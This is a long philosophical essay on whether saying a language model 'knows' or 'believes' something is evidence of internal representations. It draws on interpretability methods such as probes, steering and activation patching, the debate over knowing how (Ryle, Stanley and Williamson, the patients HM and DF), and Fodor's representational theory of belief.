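# Mentalistic descriptions of language models as evidence of internal representations

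## Descriptions, representations and what counts as evidence

"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" is a mentalistic description, meaning a statement that a system knows, believes, wants, intends or notices something. People often describe language models this way, and the models produce such sentences about themselves. Two people can accept the sentence about Paris but mean different things by it. One may mean only that the model gives the right answer when asked for the capital of France. The other may mean that a state inside the model represents this fact and that the model uses that state to produce its answer. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether mentalistic descriptions of humans and other animals give us a reason to accept the stronger claim. For language models, the question is partly experimental, because researchers can record and alter the numbers inside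 them.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Software first splits the input into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind today's large models, attention layers move information between token positions and multi-layer perceptron layers process information within each position, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Each layer uses the vector at a position to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and Millière and Buckner (2024) liken it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* to a memory that the parts of the network read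 from and write to.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they change with every text. The weights, which determine how each layer computes, stay the same after training. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. For "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

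Developers train such a network in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting how books, news articles, code and forum discussions continue, which produces a base model. In post-training, they further adjust the weights on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the Assistant is something like a character in a story that the network generates. They discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals as a reader would discuss a character's, but they consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network itself. If they are right, "the model" in the sentence about Paris can refer to either the network or the Assistant. A network that continues a story about a schoolboy who thinks the capital of France is Lyon may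 well write "Lyon" as the boy's answer, and we would not conclude from this that the network is wrong about the capital. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### Probes and steering

Researchers can't tell what information a list of activations carries by looking at it, so they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict that information from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the model under study as a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output, and the probe as a second function *g* that takes the activations *f* computes at some layer and predicts a property *z* of the input. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. To find out whether the model's first hidden layer carries information about the language of the input, a researcher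 runs many sentences through the model, records that layer's activations and feeds them to the probe, which guesses "English" or "French". The first guesses are random, and the training procedure corrects the probe's parameters after each one. If the error settles at a low value, the activations contain information about the language.

A high score can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Belinkov describes a 2019 control in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomised labels, which can only be memorised, and subtracted the resulting score from the score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes, which do little more than take a weighted sum of the activations, and small for non-linear probes. Other researchers found that probes recover a lot of information even from networks with random weights. A low score is even harder to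 interpret. Yetman considers a probe's success good evidence that information is present, but its failure poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have found it.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to see how its output changes. The simplest form, as *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) defines it, adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the residual stream at one layer. Researchers commonly obtain a concept's vector by collecting pairs of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and averaging the differences between their activations. That paper's experiments used 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions for each concept, giving 500 differences per layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests that found small average effects and low reliability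 on several datasets.

Researchers can also copy activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another, a procedure called activation patching. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces one component's activations with the stored ones. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the component carries information that helps produce the answer.

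Lindsey and colleagues ran a related experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The team found features, patterns of activity with a meaning people can recognise, for Texas. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". The model therefore seems to have gone through an intermediate step about the state. But the team also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

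### Propositions and representations

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says. It is true or false, and different people can believe the same one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and might have said "La terra si muove"; an English speaker who says "the earth moves" expresses the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state that people ascribe with a verb and a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. Someone who says that a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France ascribes such an attitude to the model. Knowing a proposition requires more than believing it, because the proposition must be true and most philosophical accounts also require something further, such as a justification.

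In the tradition of Gottlob Frege, propositions are abstract objects that exist outside space and time and have no causal effects. On this view, a researcher might find a state among a model's activations that has a proposition as its content, but not the proposition itself. An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries content about something and that the system's processing uses because it carries that content. The content need not be a whole proposition, since a state can simply represent Texas, so a system might have representations without having beliefs. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) attributes a position of this sort to the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who found it plausible that language models have mental representations but inconclusive whether these amount to beliefs or desires.

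Representations with the same content can differ in format. A printed sentence and a political map can both show that Paris is the capital of France, but only the map lets a reader measure the distance to Lyon. Format also determines how easily a system can access the content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the retina as an example. Retinal signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but in a tangled form that a linear decoder cannot read. Later stages of the visual system make this information easy to extract without adding to it.

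Information can also be present in a system that never uses it. Yetman measures presence by mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state *R* and a feature *z* of the input,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the average uncertainty about *z* and H(z | R) the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. If half the sentences in the translation example are French, H(z) is one bit. Activations that settle the language in every case carry the whole bit, and activations unrelated to the language carry none. This is a cheap property to have. Smoke carries information about fire, and a heart rate about excitement. Millière and Buckner imagine somebody throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

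A neural network can also encode information without using it. Belinkov reports an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy built training data where a linguistic property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. A probe therefore shows only that the information is present. The most direct evidence that the model uses it comes from interventions such as patching.

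Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Baker and colleagues illustrate why with people's tendency to see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain state responds to both faces and outlets. Judged by correlation alone, the state indicates that either a face or an outlet is present, and it is never wrong. It can be wrong about faces only if the system needs it for recognising faces.

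The word has a looser sense in machine learning, where almost any activation that depends on the input counts as a representation of it. Baker and colleagues defend this usage as suitable for some kinds of research. But in this sense every language model trivially has internal representations, and a description of what it knows or believes could add nothing. The question about Paris is substantive only in the stricter sense, which also requires the model to use the representation.

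Philosophers distinguish standing attitudes from those active at a given moment. People still know that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep or thinking about lunch. Similarly, a model in the middle of a cake recipe may have no activations that concern France, but most people would still say that it knows the capital. If that knowledge has a basis inside the model, it must lie in the weights. Activations can show how the model uses it on a particular occasion.

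### Bearing on structure and fixing it

An observation E supports a hypothesis H when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false:

P(E | H) > P(E | not-H).

The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after the observation are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 10, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4. If it is 1, the odds don't change, however striking the observation is.

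Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and we want to know whether it has an internal representation of that fact. The answer is strong evidence against the possibility that the model contains nothing about France, but hardly any evidence against the possibility that it has stored the question with its answer and retrieves the pair, since it would then give the same answer. The difficulty is general because, as Yetman notes, a look-up table (a list of inputs matched with outputs) can reproduce any finite function that a system computes by processing representations.

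Better-designed tests can distinguish the two. Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of move sequences from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. At its best, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. They then trained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, and 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal. A table of the moves in the reduced data would have had no entries for many of these games, so this result would be very unlikely if the model were just looking up moves. Yetman concludes that the look-up hypothesis is implausible for this model.

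Even so, evidence can make some hypotheses about a system's internal structure more probable without ruling out all but one. Yetman gives the example of a driver, Maha, who has to pick up her children from school along a route she has never taken. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in her neighbourhood. If she comes home without them, she may still have had a map, but it may have been inaccurate, or road works may have blocked the way.

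Interventions rule out more possibilities than behaviour does, but they can still leave many open. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey. According to Baker and colleagues, neuroscientists still debate exactly what it represents and in what format.

### Three inferences from descriptions to structure

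Philosophers often try to learn what mental states are from the meaning of the sentences that ascribe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this "reading off" as the primary method in theorising about propositional attitudes. Applied to a language model, the inference might start from the claim that the model knows how to translate. According to intellectualism, knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. The model therefore stands in a relation to a proposition, and so it contains a representation with that proposition as its content. The evidence here is the truth of the ascription, so anyone making the argument must first show that the model does know how to translate. The most disputed step is the last one, which moves from a claim about what a verb means to a claim about how a machine works. Critics object that this step confuses the philosophy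 of language with cognitive science.

Another argument infers internal representations from the predictive success of mentalistic descriptions. If we know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at the party, we can predict that he will stay away. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether ascribing beliefs to language models makes their outputs predictable in a similar way. If it does, one explanation would be that the models have inner states with the content of those beliefs. The paper deliberately leaves open whether a belief needs any particular kind of internal state, and accepts that a sceptic could agree with all its results and still deny that models believe anything. How much follows from predictive success depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers think believing something requires an inner representation, while others think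 it consists in being predictable in the right way.

The third inference is from a model's report about itself to the state it reports. When a person says she has just thought of Paris, others normally believe her. A language model can output the same sentence, but it has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe their own minds and bodies. In examples collected by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar, and another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody takes these sentences as evidence that the models have ancestors or a blazer, because the models would have produced them without either. The same test applies to reports about inner states, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches readers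 to treat them as weak evidence. A model's statement that it noticed a thought about Paris is evidence of that thought only if the model would have been less likely to make the statement without the thought.

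## Knowing how: from the meaning of a phrase to the nature of a skill

Anyone who argues from "the model knows how to translate" to a representation inside the model relies on intellectualism, the thesis that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition. Philosophers developed and attacked this thesis with human skills in mind, such as riding a bicycle. Much of their dispute is about what we can learn about the nature of a skill from the grammar of the phrase that describes it.

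### The regress argument

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is a relation to a true proposition, whereas knowing how to box is an ability, which Ryle took to be a complex of dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he wrote that a boxer shows his cleverness in how he gives and parries blows, not in which propositions about blows he accepts.

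Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always required considering a proposition first, such as a rule about parrying. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. To do it well, a boxer would first have to consider another proposition, perhaps about which rule suits the occasion, and another before that, and so he would never throw a punch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes Ryle's conclusion that it would be impossible "for anyone ever to break into the circle", and notes that philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct the argument.

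In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) reconstructed the regress argument against intellectualism with two premises. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it, and whenever they use their knowledge that something is the case, they contemplate the proposition they know. Given intellectualism, these premises make every action depend on an endless series of contemplations. But people digest food without knowing how to digest it, so the first premise holds only for actions that people can perform intentionally. The regress continues only if contemplating a proposition is such an action, and people constantly use their knowledge without performing any such action. For example, someone who knows that there is a door in front of him opens it without formulating the thought that a door is there.

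Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, disputed both examples. He argued that Hannah's digestive system digests the food, not Hannah, so digestion is not an example of something she does without knowing how. He also argued that the door example shows at most that people are not aware of contemplating anything, since they may do it unconsciously.

The regress argument has another weakness, which does not depend on these examples. In 1968 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, argued that a person could apply a rule without considering it if an automatic mechanism applied it. Intellectualists can therefore accept that people don't recite instructions to themselves while tying their shoes. Bartels and May (2015), in *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain*, describe how Stanley later extended Fodor's point to all knowledge. Even knowledge that Paris is the capital of France needs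 automatic mechanisms before it can affect what anyone does. So the regress argument refutes the idea that skilled people consult instructions before they act, but does not settle whether they know a proposition.

Ryle's own view, that knowing how is having an ability, also met with objections. Stanley and Williamson imagined a master pianist who has lost both arms and still knows how to play the piano, but can't. Noë compares her to a pianist without a piano, who still has the ability and lacks only a condition for using it.

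### The argument from grammar

Stanley and Williamson's case for intellectualism starts from English sentences. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) credits it with prompting the contemporary debate, and *Knowing How and ‘Knowing How’* (Cath) lays out the argument step by step.

Compare "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" with "Hannah knows where to find a nickel". Each sentence has a question embedded in it, which begins with "how" or "where". On the analysis that Stanley and Williamson use, each question has an unpronounced subject, written PRO, and a trace *t* that marks the place from which the question word has moved:

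Hannah knows [how PRO to ride a bicycle *t*]

Hannah knows [where PRO to find a nickel *t*]

The syntactic premise is that the two sentences share this structure. The semantic premise concerns what embedded questions mean. In 1977 the linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed that an embedded question denotes the set of its true answers. If Bill likes Ann and Carol and nobody else, "whom Bill likes" denotes a set of two propositions, that Bill likes Ann and that Bill likes Carol. "Hannah knows whom Bill likes" is true if and only if Hannah knows both. The sentence therefore ascribes knowledge that something is the case, even though it doesn't contain the word "that".

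To apply this to the bicycle, Stanley and Williamson have to settle how to interpret the embedded question. They take PRO to refer to Hannah and not to people in general. They take "to ride" to mean how she *can* ride and not how she ought to. And they require only one answer, since Hannah need not know every way of riding a bicycle. The result is a general condition:

"S knows how to F" is true if and only if, for some way *w*, S knows that *w* is a way for S to F.

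This condition is too easy to meet. Suppose Hannah has never been on a bicycle. A friend rides past, and an instructor truthfully tells Hannah that she could ride that way too. She now knows that this way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to ride.

Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah must think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation", where a mode of presentation is a manner of thinking about something. Suppose John sees a man with burning trousers in a mirror and does not realise that he is looking at himself. He believes that the man's trousers are on fire, but not that his own are. Similarly, Hannah can think of a way of riding as the way her friend is riding, or she can think of the same way practically. Stanley and Williamson write that thinking of it practically "undoubtedly entails the possession of certain complex dispositions".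 Cath notes that they leave open whether the practical mode is part of the sentence's meaning or only something that speakers convey by using the sentence.

So far the argument is about when sentences are true, whereas intellectualism is a thesis about knowledge. Cath gets from one to the other by disquotation, which replaces a statement about a sentence with a statement that uses it:

- "Mary knows how to juggle" is true if and only if she knows, of some way of juggling, that she can juggle in that way.
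- The same sentence is true if and only if she does know how to juggle.
- So Mary knows how to juggle if and only if she knows, of some way of juggling, that she can juggle in that way.

The conclusion is about Mary, not about English. But an "if and only if" statement does not establish that her knowing how *consists in* her knowing that. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but these are different properties.

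A further premise therefore has to connect the semantics with the nature of the state. Stanley defends it in *Know How* (2011), where he presents his account as an explanation of both what the sentences mean and what it is to know the answer to a question. He also describes a "foundational objection" to this method. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* (Stephens and Felix, 2020) quotes the passage. The objection is that scientists might discover that the states people are in when they know how to swim differ greatly from what speakers express with "Ana knows how to swim", in which case an account of the words would not be an account of the states.

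### Other languages and the practical mode

The syntactic premise is about English. In French, "she knows how to swim" is *elle sait nager*, literally "she knows to swim", which contains no question word. Stanley and Williamson used evidence from other languages to argue that "knows" has the same meaning in "knows how" and "knows that". According to Cath, Ian Rumfitt replied in 2003 that the evidence from other languages suggests that "knows" is ambiguous.

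An intellectualist could suggest that the French sentence contains an unpronounced "how". Even so, the variation is a problem for the method, because a woman who knows how to swim has the same skill whether people describe it in French or in English. If the grammar differs and the skill does not, the grammar of at least one of the languages is a poor guide to what the skill is. A critic who hopes to derive Ryle's distinction from French grammar faces the same problem.

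The practical mode of presentation has drawn more criticism. Stanley and Williamson admit that it is hard to characterise informatively, but they claim to have an "existence proof" by analogy with John and his trousers. Noë thinks the analogy fails. In John's case, we have independent grounds for thinking that both beliefs are about the same man, so the difference must lie in how John thinks of him. But he argues that we have no independent grounds for thinking that knowing how to ride a bicycle and knowing that a friend's way is a way to ride are knowledge of the same proposition. Only someone who already accepts intellectualism would think so, so the proof is circular. Noë adds that the practical mode only renames Ryle's distinction, since knowing a proposition practically still differs from knowing it in any other way.

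In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) calls Hannah's predicament the sufficiency problem. It seems that someone could know any given proposition about swimming without knowing how to swim. He argues that practical modes of presentation cannot adequately solve this problem.

Carlotta Pavese has tried to use research on movement to make the notion of a practical mode precise. When someone decides to pour a drink, her motor system forms a representation that guides the movement. According to Pavese, this representation stands for the task of pouring the drink and presents it through a practical mode, which is a method such as grasping the bottle and tipping it. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, object that such representations cannot do what Pavese's theory requires. Pavese takes practical modes to be concepts that the person grasps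 and that form part of the proposition she knows. But people in pointing experiments correct the path of their hand when the target shifts, without noticing the shift or the correction. Motor representations also carry information that people have no concept of, such as the mathematical relation between the speed and the size of a movement.

If Pavese were right, people who say that Hannah knows how to ride would be committed to her having a particular kind of internal representation. But the evidence for that representation would come from the study of movement, not from the analysis of embedded questions.

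### Reading minds off sentences

Johnson objected in 2006 that even if the linguistic premises are correct, nothing follows about knowing how, because expressions can misrepresent what they denote. For example, the noun "water" seems to present water as a continuous substance, but water consists of separate molecules. Similarly, English might present knowing how as a kind of knowing that when it is not.

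Cath replies that the argument relies on the conditions under which sentences are true, not on how words present things, so Johnson would have to deny that a theory of meaning supplies such conditions. Some theorists do deny this, and hold that a sentence's meaning only constrains how people can use it to say something true. Cath thinks the argument can survive even this because, whatever meanings are, knowing where to find a nickel is plainly knowing, of some place, that one can find a nickel there. The shared grammar is then some reason to expect the same of knowing how, although other evidence might outweigh it.

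Noë objects to using linguistic analysis as evidence about the nature of mind, because it studies how people talk. His example is his dog, Pip, who knows how to catch a Frisbee. If intellectualism is true, Pip knows some proposition about catching Frisbees. Stanley and Williamson see no problem with this, since people say just as readily that Pip knows that Noë will give him a treat after dinner. Noë agrees that people say this but thinks it is false. Pip obviously knows how to catch a Frisbee, but cognitive scientists still debate whether dogs can grasp propositions, and a theory of embedded questions should not settle that debate.

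Martin Roth and Robert Cummins agree, writing that the semantics of ordinary talk cannot "substitute for serious neuroscience or psychology". Michael Devitt does not object to semantic theories, but he thinks none of them is well enough established to overturn good psychological evidence. He believes that psychologists have good evidence that knowing how is not propositional. He therefore concludes that Stanley and Williamson's semantic theory must be wrong, though this conclusion depends on the strength of the psychological evidence.

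### HM, DF and the rats

In 1953 a surgeon removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of HM's brain to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards HM could not form lasting memories of facts or events, but the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still learn new movements. Over ten trials, he learned to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see the star, his hand and the pencil only in a mirror. Psychologists now call memory for facts and events declarative and memory for skills procedural.

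Schwartz and Drayson describe the argument that philosophers have based on such findings. Knowing how is procedural knowledge, and knowing that is declarative knowledge. HM acquired procedural knowledge when he could no longer acquire lasting declarative knowledge. Therefore, knowing how is not a kind of knowing that.

Critics of intellectualism often add an argument about the form in which the brain stores knowledge. Propositions cause nothing, so they can help to explain behaviour only as the contents of representations that do have causes and effects. When cognitive scientists call a representation propositional, they usually also mean that it has parts and a structure, as a sentence does, and that other processes are sensitive to this structure. They posit such representations to explain reasoning and language. They explain skilled movement without them, drawing instead on the interaction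 between body and environment or on connectionism, the study of neural networks. The argument is therefore directed only at sentence-like representations. Roth and Cummins allow that skills may involve representations, but they say that the ones researchers posit are generally not propositional in form.

The patient DF has great difficulty recognising objects, although her basic visual processing is intact. David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues showed her a letterbox with a rotatable slot. She had trouble matching the slot's orientation to one of several alternatives, but when asked to post a letter, she turned her hand to the correct angle as she reached out. Another patient, IG, was consciously aware of objects but could not handle them properly. Milner and Goodale explain the contrast with two pathways in the brain, a ventral one that serves recognition and conscious experience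 and a dorsal one that controls action.

Josefa Toribio argues that DF's knowledge of how to post the letter cannot be knowledge of a proposition. The proposition would have to be about the slot's orientation, and because DF can't perceive the orientation, she can't entertain the proposition. Stanley answers that she grasps the orientation non-conceptually, and Bartels and May agree.

The answer is partly right. Some state in DF's brain carries information about the slot's angle and guides her hand because it carries that information, so it is an internal representation of the angle, though one she cannot report. But researchers discovered this by comparing how well she could match the angle with how well she could post a card through the slot. Calling the state a grasp of part of a proposition adds nothing to what they found about her brain.

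Stephens and Felix appeal to research on habits. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing it after the food had lost its value. Psychologists infer that practice can tie a response directly to a situation, so that the animal no longer acts to get the outcome. Similarly, people who set out for a new office sometimes end up at the old one. An intellectualist can answer that a mere habit is not knowledge of how to do anything, although the line between habit and know-how is hard to draw in a well-practised skill.

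### Stanley's replies

In 2011 Stanley granted, for the sake of argument, that knowing how is procedural knowledge, and tried to show that procedural knowledge could be propositional. Psychologists already divide declarative memory by content into episodic memory, which concerns events in relation to the person who remembers them, and semantic memory, which concerns general facts. Stanley suggested that procedural memory might also differ only in its content, which would be propositions about ways of acting.

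Schwartz and Drayson respond that this shows only that procedural knowledge could be propositional, which Stanley's critics had never denied. The critics had claimed that propositions explain nothing in the best scientific accounts of procedural knowledge, and Stanley offered no account in which they do. Jessica Brown noticed that he may also have given up part of his original thesis. If procedural and declarative knowledge are distinct, knowing how could be propositional and still be a different kind of knowledge from knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

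Stanley also defends his account by saying that it is meant to be "entirely neutral on how propositional knowledge is realized in the brain". He even considers it consistent with the view that minds contain no representations. This protects intellectualism from the objection that skilled movement involves no inner sentences. But it also means that intellectualism cannot be used to infer internal representations. If Hannah could know the proposition about riding a bicycle with or without a representation of it, her knowing it is no reason to think that she has one.

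Two years later, Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer took a different approach to HM. They accept that one part of skill is not propositional: motor acuity, the precision that comes with practice. But they argue that skilled action also requires knowledge of what to do. HM received spoken instructions each time he performed the task, and other patients with amnesia could perform similar tasks only on days when someone instructed them.

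This does weaken the argument from HM. He had just been told what to do when he traced the star, so his case does not show that anyone can exercise a skill without having any facts in mind. But Stanley and Krakauer also claim that skills in general depend on a large and growing body of knowledge about the activity, and HM's case is poor evidence for that. Schwartz and Drayson point out that his working memory was intact and that he could repeat six or seven digits. Working memory can hold a set of instructions, but it holds little and only briefly. A large and growing body of knowledge would have to be in long-term declarative memory, which HM could no longer add to. His precision was presumably what improved over his ten trials, and Stanley and Krakauer agree that precision is not propositional.

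### Three readings of "propositional"

By this point the parties are plainly using "propositional" in different senses. Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, extracts three from Bartels and May. On the representational reading, a state is propositional if it involves a representation structured like a sentence. On the conscious-availability reading, the person must be able to bring the content to mind and put it into words. On the semantic reading, it is enough that people correctly ascribe the state using a proposition, whatever the state's inner form.

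Devitt considers it soft-minded to credit a desert ant with propositional attitudes merely because it can find its way back to the nest. Bartels and May think he seems right only if having such an attitude means consciously entertaining something like a sentence. On the representational reading, the ant's nervous system would have to encode a navigation rule in symbols, but the rule would not need to be conscious. On the semantic reading, the ant needs neither the symbols nor any consciousness of a rule.

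Bartels and May deny that any of these readings separates practical from theoretical knowledge. Some physicians, for instance, are skilled at a procedure and can also describe very well how they do it, so knowing how can be consciously available. Bartels and May agree with Stanley that all knowledge is propositional in the semantic sense, and they explain the special features of skill by its reliance on nonconceptual representations.

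### One thesis or two

Stanley and his critics could both be right if he is using "propositional" in the semantic sense and they are using it in the representational sense. Eva-Maria Jung and Albert Newen drew roughly this conclusion in 2011. In their view, some philosophers are analysing the concept of knowing how while others are investigating the information processing behind skills, and the two projects look like rivals only because philosophers illegitimately mix them. Glauer similarly distinguishes between analysing ascriptions and explaining capacities. People say that a person, not her brain, knows how to ride a bicycle, while the representations that interest Bartels and May belong to the cognitive system that enables her to ride. Glauer concludes that Stanley's analysis implies nothing about her cognitive representations, and he compares ascribing a proposition to taking a measurement.

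In a 2011 paper, Glick traced the confusion to an ambiguity in intellectualism. According to weak intellectualism, knowing how is knowledge that has a proposition as its object. According to strong intellectualism, it is theoretical knowledge, the kind epistemologists study, with at least some of the features they usually ascribe to it, such as a need for justification. The linguistic argument supports only the weak thesis, because its premises concern what "knows" relates a person to, not what the relation is like.

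Cath thinks a defender of the strong thesis could add such a premise. If "knows" always stands for the same relation, and knowing that something is so requires a justified belief, then knowing how requires one too. But he has also devised a case that casts doubt on this. A disgruntled author fills a manual with false instructions. In a single copy, a computer error during printing replaces the entry on light bulbs with random text that, by coincidence, is correct. Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light bulbs, reads that copy to learn how to change one. He then seems to know how to change a light bulb, although most epistemologists hold that a belief which is true by this kind of luck is not knowledge.

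Stanley concedes that Charlie seems to know how, but denies that he does. He imagines a variant in which Charlie learns by similar luck where to buy a bulb. Charlie again seems to have the knowledge, but nobody would conclude that knowing-where is something other than knowing-that. Cath replies that an intellectualist could just as well accept that Charlie knows how, and conclude that one kind of knowing-that is compatible with luck, namely a true belief that can reliably guide action. Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, defends a version of intellectualism on which some states of knowledge do not require justification and some do not require belief. These moves make intellectualism easier to defend against cases like Charlie's, but they also mean that we learn less about a person from hearing that she knows a proposition.

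Schwartz and Drayson think that both sides are asking whether practical knowledge is a relation to a proposition, and that they give incompatible answers. Stanley and Williamson used their account to draw conclusions about conscious experience from the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen it. They could hardly have done so if their subject had been only the meaning of English sentences. Devitt and his allies cite psychology because they think that science should inform any account of what mental states are.

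Schwartz and Drayson argue that the two sides differ over what evidence they will admit, and that the intellectualists are inconsistent about this. Stanley allows that scientists may discover that our one concept of knowledge covers different kinds of thing. But he also says that intellectualism could be correct even if science could not make sense of ordinary propositional attitudes. He and Krakauer cite studies of amnesia in support of their view, yet they treat a claim based largely on semantics as enough to refute a basic assumption of neuroscience. Schwartz and Drayson do not object to philosophers rejecting scientific evidence about the nature of mental states, or to their weighing it against semantic evidence, but they do object to switching between the two approaches when convenient.

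Schwartz and Drayson are convincing about what the participants meant. Whether the two answers are incompatible depends on what it takes to stand in a relation to a proposition, and they mention several possibilities. Someone might be related to a proposition by having the right dispositions, such as to assent to it and reason from it, by being in a state with the right causes and effects, or by having an internal representation with the proposition as its content. The absence of sentence-like representations counts against intellectualism only if the relation requires them.

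Fodor believed that an organism can be related to a proposition only through an internal representation, and wrote in 1978 that he could think of no other mechanism. An intellectualist needs this premise to argue from "Hannah knows how to ride" to a representation in Hannah, and Devitt needs it to argue from the lack of a representation to the falsity of intellectualism. The premise is a claim about how minds work, so studying the phrase "knows how" cannot establish it. Inferring a representation from the phrase without defending such a premise confuses the philosophy of language with cognitive science. Stanley does not make this mistake, since he claims to be neutral about what goes on in the brain.

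On the semantic reading, someone who accepts the linguistic premises may infer from "Hannah knows how to ride" that Hannah knows a proposition. This inference does not bear on whether she has an internal representation. Her riding may well be evidence about her brain, since some kinds of brain are more likely than others to produce it, but classifying her skill as propositional knowledge does not strengthen that evidence.

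If "propositional" means consciously available, we can't reliably infer that someone has propositional knowledge from the fact that she knows how to do something. We have to ask her whether she can state what she knows. DF knows how to post the letter but cannot report the angle of the slot, whereas many physicians can explain what their hands are doing.

If "knows how" is read as attributing a representation, the phrase is no better as evidence that one exists, but researchers can look for the representation directly. According to Wallis (2008), they would have to find knowledge encoded in something like linguistic expressions, which must play a causal role when the person exercises the skill. Most cognitive scientists think nothing of the kind exists for mirror tracing or cycling. For a language model that knows how to translate, researchers would have to look in the model's activations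 and weights.

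## Believing: an inner representation or a pattern in behaviour

Fodor's premise that an organism can be related to a proposition only through an internal representation is part of a theory of belief. If the theory is correct, "the model believes that Paris is in France" is true only if the model contains a representation of that fact. Other philosophers think such a sentence can be true of a system regardless of what it contains, as long as the system acts, or would act, in the right way.

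### Fodor's case for inner representations

According to representationalism about belief, believing something requires an internal representation that has that content and plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then thinks about other things. Days later, Kai watches a video about molluscs with a daughter and tells her about the snails. A representationalist would say that Kai stored a representation of the fact while reading, and that it later helped cause the remark. Most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view.

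In Fodor's version, an organism believes that *P* if and only if it stands in a certain relation *R* to a mental representation that means that *P*. *R* consists in how the organism uses the representation, for instance to draw conclusions and decide how to achieve its goals. If the organism used the same representation differently, it might desire that *P* instead.

His argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts from how well people predict one another. A stranger phones Fodor from Arizona and invites him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and promises to be on the 3 p.m. flight, and when he lands the stranger is waiting at the airport. The two men coordinated their movements across a continent on the strength of a few words. Fodor thinks people manage this with generalisations such as the following:

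If someone wants *P*, believes that *P* will not happen unless *Q*, and believes that he can bring about *Q*, then, other things being equal, he will try to bring about *Q*.

If John wants rain, and believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car, we expect him to wash his car. Fodor argues that the success of such predictions would be a miracle if the beliefs and desires people ascribe to one another were not mostly real. He holds that beliefs help cause behaviour, including the movements of John's arms as he washes the car, and that anything with causal powers is material. What a belief causes also depends on its content. If John had believed that it would not rain unless he watered his lawn, he would have watered the lawn instead. Fodor concludes that beliefs are material states inside the believer which have both contents and causal powers.

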